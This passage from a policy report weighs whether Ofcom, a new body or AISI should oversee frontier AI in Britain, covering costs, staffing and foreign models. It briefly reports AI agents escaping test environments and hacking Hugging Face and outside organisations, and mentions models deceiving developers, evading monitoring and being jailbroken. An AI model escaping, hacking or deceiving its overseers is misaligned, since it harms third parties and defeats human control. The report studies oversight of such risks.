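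Ofcom describes itself as having a "bias against intervention" and looks for the least intrusive method that will work. Companies in its sectors can adopt AI without asking permission, provided they are confident of doing so responsibly. This approach suits broadband and broadcasting, where a bad product can usually be corrected after launch, but it would be less suited to a power to hold back a model before release. Ofcom promises to act promptly where Parliament has given it a specific duty, so a clear statutory duty might be enough to change its approach. Its staff would still have to learn when to use the kind of power they normally try to avoid.

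By contrast, the US government acted on the models themselves in June. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted organisations. AISI, the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards before launch. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The US Department of Commerce was still concerned that people could get round the safeguards, and the government imposed export controls within days.

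The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, including Americans. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. British customers had lost access to a leading model because of an American order, and no British regulator had a comparable power over frontier models at the time. The order was fast but very blunt, and a British power to stop models could have the same fault unless Parliament let the regulator restrict particular uses or versions.

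The June dispute is also relevant to the split model. AISI had tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, had not found a universal jailbreak, but officials in Washington still saw enough risk to intervene. Both positions could be reasonable, because a narrower weakness can still be serious. If Ofcom had been the enforcer, it would have had to decide how serious a weakness justified stopping a release. It could have used AISI's test results, but they would not have settled the question, and Ofcom would have needed its own staff who understood what the tests had and had not covered.

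The government has since started using frontier AI for defence. In October, Narayan, the AI minister, set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Narayan said two pilots had already used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weak points (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Anything that makes developers keep their best models out of Britain therefore harms its security as well as its commerce.

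### The September release that AISI did not test

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 after giving American testing bodies, but not AISI, access to it. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic had no legal duty to announce the omission, and the public learned of it about a week later from the *Financial Times*.

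The company also released Fable 5.1, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cyber security and science (TechSpot). Fable 5.1 was broadly available, while only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5.1 was the more useful version to test.

Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. Its statement leaves unclear how far the restriction was Anthropic's own decision. The voluntary system still gave AISI access to at least one of the most important models. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, whose hacking capability OpenAI rates as "critical".

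Anthropic faced no reported sanction in Britain. No British law required it to submit the model, so a regulator would have had nothing to enforce. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A public rebuke would have been risky, because the government needed the company's goodwill to test its next model. The episode confirmed a fear in Britain, reported by Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

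More support for that fear came on 25 September, when Reuters reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). American officials wanted to make sure their own country's systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic's new model was its second in a month that AISI had not received (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

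Ministers got the access back by lobbying. Washington had dropped its request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), just over two weeks after the request became public. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but conceded to Bloomberg that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That caution seems right, because the Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists whether developers may share models with foreign governments among the matters it leaves unclear.

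If Parliament had already passed a law giving a regulator access to any model offered in Britain, its coverage of Mythos 5.1 would have depended on how it treated related products. A law that treated each product separately would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British organisations. Under a law that applied to the underlying model, the regulator could have demanded a version without safeguards as a condition of selling Fable 5.1 in Britain. That version would have been much the same as Mythos 5.1.

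Anthropic might then have faced a British duty to hand over the model and an American request to withhold it. It could have defied Washington, paid a British fine or stopped selling Fable 5.1 in Britain. Withdrawal might well have been the easiest option, but AISI would still not have seen the model and British businesses would have lost a product. But a legal duty would also have given Anthropic a reason to press Washington for permission, and ministers could have cited the law instead of relying on goodwill. Which effect would have been stronger depends mainly on how much the British market is worth to the company. It would have made little difference whether Ofcom or a new body sent the demand.

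### Missing powers, expertise and coordination

Most of what went wrong happened because regulators lacked the necessary powers. Ofcom could not investigate how standalone Grok made illegal images, and nobody could require Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1. A law could give those powers to Ofcom, a new body or an enforcer working with AISI. Without one, reassigning responsibilities would change nothing, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum could not help because it has no powers of its own. Ofcom's practical advantage is that it already has investigators and an enforcement procedure, which let it open a formal case against X within a week.

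The evidence on expertise is more mixed. Ofcom has done modest technical work on AI, including an experiment that showed how far somebody could remove common watermarks, which help people trace an image's origin. It still did not know what Grok was doing until it investigated. AISI's skills would not necessarily have helped, since its best-known work concerns dangers such as hacking, and the Grok problem was visible to anybody using X. Requiring companies to tell the regulator about risky new features would probably have helped more. For Mythos, where the danger was technical, regulators relied on AISI's findings. A new body would have had to do the same unless Parliament had built it out of AISI.

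British agencies coordinated better than critics of a crowded regulatory field might have expected. Ofcom worked with the ICO on Grok and with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on Mythos. But these were fairly easy tests, because the agencies were exchanging information and issuing warnings, and none had to persuade another to stop a product. Good relations also could not solve the problem of divided responsibility in the Grok case. Ofcom was responsible for the spread of images on X and the ICO for the use of personal data, but nobody was responsible for the safety of the model as a whole.

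| What was missing | Existing regulator | New body | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over the developer | Cured by a new law | Cured by a new law, after a longer setup | Cured by a new law |
| Ability to test a model for dangerous skills | Cured only if it hires or borrows testers | Cured if Parliament builds it out of AISI | Cured if AISI can share its findings |
| One body responsible for the whole model | Cured | Cured | Partly cured, because testing and enforcement stay apart |
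| Reliable access when Washington objects | Not cured | Not cured | Not cured |

These entries rest on very few cases. None required a British regulator to decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release, so they cannot show whether Ofcom would do that well. The Grok case involved illegal images on a social network, which is close to Ofcom's ordinary work and probably an easier test than a dispute over hacking or biology would be. There was no specialist AI regulator to compare with Ofcom. The incidents also became public, but a reporting duty would matter most for the near misses that companies keep to themselves.

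The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix by institutional design. The September dispute ended because a British minister persuaded the American government to change its position, and any frontier regulator would sometimes need the same help. But a regulator is supposed to be independent of ministers, so Parliament would have to decide how the two could work together on access without letting ministers offer concessions on enforcement in exchange for it.

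## Staff, skills and cost in audits and estimates

Ofcom and the CMA are much larger than AISI, but AISI has the engineers who test frontier models. This largely supports the claim that existing regulators lack frontier expertise. That gap is a weaker argument for a new body than it seems, because a new regulator would have to find the same engineers, and testing models is only part of the job.

### Four kinds of expertise

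Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model cannot break into a water company's control system. An evaluator could check by giving the model hacking tools and a copy of such a system. If the model fails, the evaluator must work out whether it lacks the ability or the test was poor, perhaps by rewording the instructions or switching off the safeguards. Such testing requires machine-learning engineers, security specialists and, if the results are to affect the launch, access to the model before release.

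Judging a safety case takes different skills. A safety case is a company's structured argument that its system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The assessor must notice when the tests are too weak to support the conclusion, but does not have to repeat them. Suppose the developer reports that the model made 20 attempts to break in and failed every time. If its true chance of success were 2% per attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would still have a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of failing all 20. The result is therefore quite compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 50 attempts, and a criminal can easily make that many. The developer would need to run about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A good statistician could point this out without using the model.

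Britain has experienced assessors of safety cases, but they mostly work outside the bodies suggested for overseeing frontier AI. HSE assesses safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation does so for nuclear sites. Their staff know how to challenge a company's argument about a rare disaster. They would still need help with AI evidence, because engineers can measure a valve's failure rate over years, while a model may respond quite differently to a reworded question.

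Investigating a company is more familiar work for Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Investigators have to know which documents to demand, spot what is missing from the reply and interview staff who have lawyers beside them. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* reports around £200 million in penalties from competition enforcement. Ofcom also has competition powers and can enforce consumer law.

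Defending a decision in court requires habits that researchers may not have. A tribunal would want to know exactly which version of the model the evaluators tested, who had access to it, and why they left out some of the results. Notes that are good enough for a research paper might not hold up under cross-examination. AISI has had no reason to work to that standard, since nobody can appeal against a voluntary test. Ofcom or the CMA could teach AISI's staff a good deal about how to do so.

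### Staff, pay and computing power

The Competition and Markets Authority had 977 people on its payroll in July 2026, equivalent to 949 full-time staff. More than half were in the two grades just below the senior civil service. Its relevant costs averaged £133.6 million a year over the three years to March 2026, according to its *CMA impact assessment 2025 to 2026*. Specialists in its data and technology unit study how companies' algorithms affect customers and competitors.

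Ofcom is larger, with at least 1,400 staff if the online safety posts it planned in 2023 are added to its 2020 staff. In 2025 it counted more than 100 technology experts, around 60 of them in AI. On paper, it has about as many technical staff as AISI.

But "AI expert" covers many kinds of work. In its 2026 AI strategy, Ofcom describes organising its data on spectrum licences and online safety so that AI tools can use it. It is also studying telecoms customers' experiences with AI tools and how the language people use about chatbots affects their trust in them. Its papers on deepfakes compare ways to prevent them, such as developers filtering a model's output and search engines downranking the worst sites. This work is useful to a communications regulator, but none of it involves measuring whether a model can attack a network or evade its developer's control.

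The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than £15 million to give in research grants. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ. Its researchers study cyber attacks, safeguards, control of AI systems, and whether models can copy themselves or manipulate people. It describes its other staff as working on policy, strategy and operations, and does not mention investigators or litigators.

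AISI also has priority access to public computing equipment worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with others. This includes machines in the AI Research Resource, a national network for researchers. The UK government (2025) promised to expand the public supply of computing at least twentyfold by 2030, starting with a new supercomputer that would double the network's capacity. AISI needs computing power most when it runs open-weight models or trains small ones for research. Developers run closed models on their own servers, so for those models AISI mainly needs permission and enough access to use them.

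Pay is a problem for all three bodies, though AISI has partly solved it. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with packages of between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, more than half the package was an allowance for technical talent, added to an ordinary civil service salary. Leading developers still pay far more, but the allowance shows that ministers can raise pay for a small group without creating a new regulator. Ofcom or the CMA could do something similar if ministers agreed, although existing staff, such as telecoms lawyers, might resent engineers earning twice their salary.

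| | Ofcom | CMA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | At least 1,400 (estimate) | 977 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Technical work | Mostly online safety, telecoms and data | Mostly algorithms and markets | Testing frontier models and safeguards |
| Pay | Slightly more flexible than the civil service | Civil service scales | Civil service scales plus a technical allowance |
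| Computing | No comparable allocation | No comparable allocation | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of equipment |
| Annual budget | £66 million for online safety alone (2023 estimate for 2024–25) | £133.6 million | £66 million, before new money in autumn 2026 |
| Unreleased models | No general right or agreement | No general right or agreement | By agreement, with gaps |

The last row is less secure than the others because a developer can withdraw access much faster than AISI can lose its staff. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI, and in 2024 MPs were already "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. Access also helps AISI recruit, since testing a model before almost anybody else is one of the few things it can offer that a university cannot. If developers stopped cooperating, AISI would probably lose some of its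 best people too.

### Studies of regulators' capacity

In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how ready regulators were to oversee AI and to use it themselves, and what hindered them. For *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, its researchers reviewed existing work and held interviews and group discussions with regulators' staff. They found gaps in knowledge, skills and coordination, and recommended a common hub where regulators could share training, tools and advice. The hub would be housed in a politically independent institution with expertise in AI.

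The study is a useful record of what regulators thought they lacked, but it did not test anyone's ability, and some staff may not have known enough to recognise a gap. It was published months before ChatGPT launched, and the regulators were thinking mostly about AI in their own sectors, such as software that helps a bank decide on loans. AISI has since become something like the hub for frontier models, but it is part of government and regulators have no right to its services.

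Later evidence is patchy. The National Audit Office examined Ofcom's preparations for online safety in 2023, but not whether its staff could assess an advanced model. Ofcom and its sponsoring department then declined the Public Accounts Committee's request for regular skills audits. From 2024 onwards, many regulators published AI strategies describing their own teams, but a regulator that wants more work or a bigger budget has reasons to describe its skills in a way that helps its case. Nobody appears to have independently audited frontier expertise across Ofcom, the CMA and AISI. An audit would cost little compared with choosing the wrong body. Auditors could give each body the same safety case with known flaws and count how many its staff found.

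The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November 2026 that Britain must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its frontier capabilities. Refreshing them matters because an engineer who left a leading developer two years ago will know how to design an experiment but may never have worked with the kind of model now on sale. Any regulator would therefore need to keep bringing in people from the companies it oversees, which adds knowledge but also some risk of capture.

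### The £10 million for regulators

In February 2024, in the UK government's response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers set out how they would strengthen regulators' capabilities. They promised £10 million to help regulators develop research and practical tools. MPs thought this far too little. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) divided the money equally among 14 regulators and compared one share with the turnover of Microsoft in Britain:

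£10,000,000 ÷ 14 ≈ £714,000

£714,000 ÷ Microsoft's annual UK turnover ≈ 0.0085%

The percentage implies an annual turnover of about £8.4 billion. At that rate, Microsoft would take in £714,000 from British customers in roughly 45 minutes and £10 million in about ten and a half hours.

This comparison is not a very good measure of what regulators need. Microsoft earns most of that money from products that have little to do with frontier AI, and a regulator does not have to match a company's sales to supervise it. The £10 million also came on top of the regulators' existing budgets, and ministers did not have to divide it equally. A small regulator with little AI in its sector might have needed almost nothing.

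One regulator's share, £714,000, would pay for fewer than five experienced model evaluators for a year if each costs £150,000, including pension and employer's taxes. AISI's annual budget is about 92 times that share. On that comparison, the committee was right, at least about frontier models. The money could have paid for training or a pilot project, but it could not have given 14 regulators a lasting ability to test models.

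Most of the large sums announced since then have gone to central government. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, includes an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. This would raise AISI's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

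The Treasury's other AI security measures were £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for cyber defences. The biosecurity money includes funding for a new laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than AISI's new funding. The credits will speed up the laboratory's work, but they also give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies that a frontier law would regulate.

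Ministers have therefore strengthened AISI's ability to test AI models without funding a regulator to enforce rules on them. This makes it cheaper for Ofcom or a new body to rely on AISI and harder to justify a second testing centre. Ministers also used the AI Opportunities Action Plan to ask regulators to show how they were supporting growth, which is why Ofcom's 2026 strategy strongly emphasises helping companies adopt AI.

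### The Frontier Economics model

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), produced for the government, is the best-known economic comparison of a central AI regulator with existing regulators. It modelled two hypothetical arrangements, a central AI regulator and changes to sectoral regulation to deal with AI risks, against a baseline in which Britain added no AI-specific rules.

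The model starts from a forecast of the British AI market without new rules and adjusts it for four effects on AI companies:

- Regulators prohibit some products, and the revenue from them disappears.
- Companies respond to the cost of complying with the rules.
- Customers may trust AI more or less, which changes how much of it they buy and how much data they share.
- Uncertainty about regulation affects investment.

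Frontier Economics also estimated the costs to the government and to other companies that build AI systems for internal use. It discussed trade and the prevention of harm without putting figures on them.

The study's main result is that British AI revenue from 2023 to 2032 would total £3 billion more under sectoral regulation than under a central regulator. Both arrangements would reduce revenue compared with the baseline, according to a summary of the study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2023).

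The £3 billion gap between the two arrangements over ten years averages £300 million a year. Frontier Economics also cited forecasts that the British market would grow from £16.7 billion in 2020 to £30 billion in 2025 and as much as £82.5 billion in 2040. If growth were smooth between those dates, the market would total about £360 billion from 2023 to 2032, and £3 billion would be less than 1% of that. The model's baseline may differ from this path, but the gap is clearly small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the market.

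A more serious difficulty is that the options in the UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* differed in their rules as well as their regulator. The central regulator would impose mandatory requirements on businesses in line with the EU's AI Act, while existing regulators would have a duty to consider a set of general principles, with "no new mandatory obligations for businesses". Strict rules enforced by Ofcom would probably cost companies more than light rules enforced by a new body, so comparing these options cannot show what the institution itself costs.

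Frontier Economics found that prohibiting products had a much larger effect on the market than any other measure. The £3 billion may therefore depend heavily on how many products a central regulator would ban. The firm also found that greater customer trust could offset much of the cost, though it had little evidence on how regulation affects trust. If people trusted a specialist regulator more than a group of sector regulators, the gap could shrink or reverse.

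Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what Britain would lose. Frontier Economics says in the annexes that it would ideally have measured the value added to or removed from the economy, including lost productivity and the benefits customers would miss. It thought the true cost could exceed its figures because other industries depend on AI. But the model also leaves out the value of the harm that regulation prevents. If a stricter regulator prevented a single disaster costing more than £3 billion, the ranking could change, and the model cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

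The study is dated March 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and its examples of harm are mostly about discrimination, privacy and targeted advertising. It covers the more than 1,000 AI firms then operating in Britain, which had over 35,000 employees, and ordinary businesses that built their own AI tools. Frontier Economics warned that the ordinary businesses could face high costs. A frontier law would exempt nearly all of these companies and regulate perhaps five developers, mostly foreign. The £3 billion figure is a reasonable warning against broad, badly targeted regulation, but it is not an estimate of what a narrow frontier regulator would cost.

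### What a narrow regulator might cost

This rough estimate assumes that the enforcer needs 80 people for its main work, including investigators, lawyers and 15 engineers who can assess safety cases, at an average cost of £130,000 each. A new body would need another 63 people in corporate roles if those roles made up 44% of its posts, as they did in Ofcom's early recruitment for online safety. Ofcom might need only 30 more, because it already has some of these staff. The table assumes that each corporate post costs £80,000 and that a separate testing centre would cost £66 million a year, the same as AISI.

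| Arrangement | Main staff (£ million) | Corporate staff (£ million) | New testing centre (£ million) | Extra annual cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom enforces, AISI tests | 10.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 12.8 |
| New body enforces, AISI tests | 10.4 | 5.0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Parliament builds the new body out of AISI | 10.4 | 5.0 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Ofcom enforces and runs its own tests | 10.4 | 2.4 | 66.0 | 78.8 |
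| New body enforces and runs its own tests | 10.4 | 5.0 | 66.0 | 81.4 |

On these assumptions, choosing Ofcom over a new body saves less than £3 million a year, while using AISI's tests instead of duplicating them saves £66 million. The salaries and staff numbers are guesses, and the table leaves out start-up costs, court cases and any growth in AISI's workload. But the savings from Ofcom's existing corporate staff would have to be far larger to matter as much as the testing arrangements. Even £15.4 million, split between five developers through fees, would be about £3 million each.

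For the CMA, the effect on its targets might matter more than the money. It aims to deliver direct financial benefits to consumers of at least ten times its relevant costs, and it estimated that it delivered 24.7 times those costs over the three years to March 2026. Adding £12.8 million of AI safety work would raise its costs but probably not the benefits it counts, since consumers do not save money when a dangerous model stays off the market. The ratio would fall to about 22.5, which is still far above the target, but a manager who needed to cut spending could raise the ratio by cutting the AI team first.

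### Ways to borrow expertise

The quickest way for a regulator without model evaluators to get some is to borrow them from AISI on secondment. With ten, Ofcom could start assessing safety cases within weeks of getting its powers. But ten people could be close to a tenth of AISI's technical staff, and both bodies would presumably need them most when an important new model was about to appear. The Building Safety Regulator had the same problem with its borrowed experts. Full-time secondments of a year or two would keep Ofcom and AISI from competing for the evaluators' time each day, though Ofcom would lose knowledge whenever a secondee went back.

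Secondment could also undermine AISI's promises of confidentiality. An engineer who had seen a developer's unreleased model at AISI would still know its weaknesses after moving to Ofcom. Parliament could bar secondees from cases about companies they had recently tested, but there are so few developers to regulate that this might rule out most of the useful people. It would be easier to send Ofcom's investigators to AISI instead. They could spend six months learning how evaluators work, without seeing confidential results, and return knowing what to ask for.

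Shared testing would require less work from AISI's staff. AISI publishes many of its tools as open source, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so Ofcom could use them without permission. A law could require the developer to run an agreed set of tests while the regulator's engineers watched. Ofcom already has a similar power to observe tests of online services. Outside evaluators, whom the Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to support, could repeat a sample of the tests to check for errors.

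The tests are harder to provide than the software, however. If a developer knows the exact questions in advance, it can train the model to pass without making it much safer, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. Some tests are also too dangerous to share widely, such as those that measure how well a model can help with a biological weapon. AISI would probably have to keep designing and running these itself, under security that Ofcom has no other reason to build.

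The AI Security Institute (AISI) could instead act as technical adviser, defining good practice while the regulator decided whether companies had followed it. It has begun the technical work. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published on 12 October, proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI believes that rapid progress has outpaced several existing methods of managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. But it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so another body would have to turn its advice into law.

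Good standards would reduce the expertise a regulator needed. Checking whether a company ran 150 attempts under specified conditions is much easier than deciding how many it should have run. But standards can go out of date before anyone formally adopts them, and developers that help to write them will probably favour the tests they already pass. A regulator that only enforced the standard could therefore approve a dangerous model whose developer had followed every step.

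Whichever of these methods Parliament chose, the enforcer would need enough engineers of its own to question AISI's advice, notice when a standard no longer suited the newest models and explain a decision to a tribunal. The 15 engineers in the cost example would cost about £2 million. Ofcom may already employ a few people who could do this work with training, and it could begin hiring the rest before a bill passed. A new body would recruit from the same small group of engineers, and either regulator would probably hire some of them from AISI.

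## Where other jurisdictions have placed frontier AI oversight

New York, California and the EU have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and none set up a free-standing regulator to enforce them. New York added an office to its financial regulator. California uses its emergency services office and its attorney general. The EU relies on the AI Office, a unit inside the European Commission. Parliament would follow common practice if it chose an existing regulator, but the two American laws require much less of their regulators than most British proposals would.

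Laws on AI products, such as software that sorts job applications, are separate from frontier AI oversight. Most companies that sell these products have never trained a frontier model. Germany gave oversight of these products to an existing regulator much like Ofcom, while Spain created a new agency.

### New York's financial regulator

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also gives the department authority over large AI developers, including those with no connection to finance.

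New York's legislators changed who receives AI developers' documents under the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version on 19 December 2025. It required developers to show their full safety protocols to the state's emergency services division and attorney general, and to commission an independent audit every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It drops the compulsory audit and sends developers' reports to the new office in the state's financial regulator.

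The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. Every three months, they must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may not operate a frontier model in the state without registering and paying their share of the office's costs.

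Registration is much weaker than a licence because the office does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Its staff need to check that companies submit their documents, that the documents contain what the law requires and that companies follow their own frameworks. A financial regulator does similar work with banks, so it is a fairly sensible choice for this law.

The official reason for the choice was more general. According to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, acting superintendent Kaitlin Asrow cited the department's experience of balancing innovation with safeguards. Most regulators could claim the same experience, and British ministers gave similar reasons for choosing Ofcom in 2020. Keshav Narayan (2026) identifies a more specific advantage in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. Financial regulators already have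 a shared platform that could carry confidential AI safety reports securely between states. Using it could save New York from building its own system, though it would not help anyone assess the reports' contents.

The office had no full-time staff until 21 September 2026, nine months after Hochul approved the first version of the Act. Its first full-time hire was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, who became deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

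The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York had no enforcement record by December 2026. From that date, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of revenue. Ofcom could fine the same company up to 10% of revenue, or $50 million, for an online safety breach.

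The Act's definition of an incident is also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories are stolen model weights that lead to death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an unreleased model escaped and copied a hospital's patient records, its developer might therefore not have to report the incident to the office, unless the model had deceived the developer in that way. The office could learn of the escape later from a quarterly summary, but only if the developer had assessed the risk. Moving the office to another department would not close this gap, which comes from the Act's definition.

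### California's emergency services office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Developers have 15 days to file a report, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

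The rest of the law resembles New York's. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, update them every year, and publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*). They must also send the emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use (text in Sidley's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

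California's emergency office is a reasonable place to send an urgent warning, since its staff are used to deciding quickly whom to alert, but a less obvious place to send a 40-page account of how a model evaded its monitoring. The law doesn't require the office to test models or decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, so California didn't need to hire a team of evaluators first.

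California and New York both separate the body that receives companies' reports from the one that goes to court. This is a mild form of the split model. The British worry about voluntary disclosure does not arise, because companies must file the reports by law and passing one to the attorney general therefore breaks no promise. New York's Act even directs the office that receives the reports to consider doing so.

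California's law also lets a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved (CounselStack). New York has a similar provision. A British law could likewise accept an incident report written for another government, provided the British regulator received a copy and the foreign definition of an incident was at least as broad as the British one.

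### The AI Office inside the European Commission

The European Commission decided on 24 January 2024 to create the AI Office, about six months before the EU's AI Act came into force, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Commission already proposed laws, enforced competition rules and supervised the largest online platforms. Putting the office inside the Commission gave the EU a single enforcer for general-purpose models, whereas 27 national regulators might have reached different conclusions about the same model.

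The Act's duties on model developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026)). These powers are much closer to what a British frontier regulator would need than any in New York or California. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with specific dangers, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

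The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. This was quick for a regulator, though the Office had two and a half years to prepare and could probably have sent them on the first day.

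The harder cases came in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

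It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Act's duty to control dangerous models does not apply during testing, when some models first become dangerous. A British bill that copied the EU's wording would have the same gap, whichever regulator enforced it.

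In late November the European Commission's AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So four months after the Hugging Face attack, the regulator did not have a reliable count. OpenAI had filed one incident report in September, about a hijacked German wiki, but the Commission had announced no enforcement step when The Next Web published *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Campaigners and researchers have since asked EU leaders to use their full range of powers, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing products from the market. They also want the EU to check developers' claims itself, because many of the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare.

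Staffing explains part of the caution. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The office has more than 30 companies to question, so it has roughly one compliance official for each. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a study by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 on the safety and compliance teams.

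AISI has more technical specialists than those two teams have people, but it has no powers. The AI Office can compel access to a model but may struggle to find enough people to examine it, even though it is part of a very large institution.

The Commission's other duties also affect the AI Office. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law for digital markets, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The dispute was not about AI safety, but commissioners will have to take it into account the next time the AI Office considers fining an American developer. Ofcom would face a similar problem if it oversaw frontier AI, because American critics already object to its enforcement of the Online Safety Act.

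Enforcing both laws within the European Commission also did not remove the boundaries between them. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's counterpart to the Online Safety Act, and a team separate from the AI Office enforces that law. Policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald argues that the two teams need to connect their risk assessments (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If Ofcom took on frontier models, its online safety group and its AI division would have to connect their risk assessments for any developer with a search chatbot.

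### Germany, Spain and the rules for AI products

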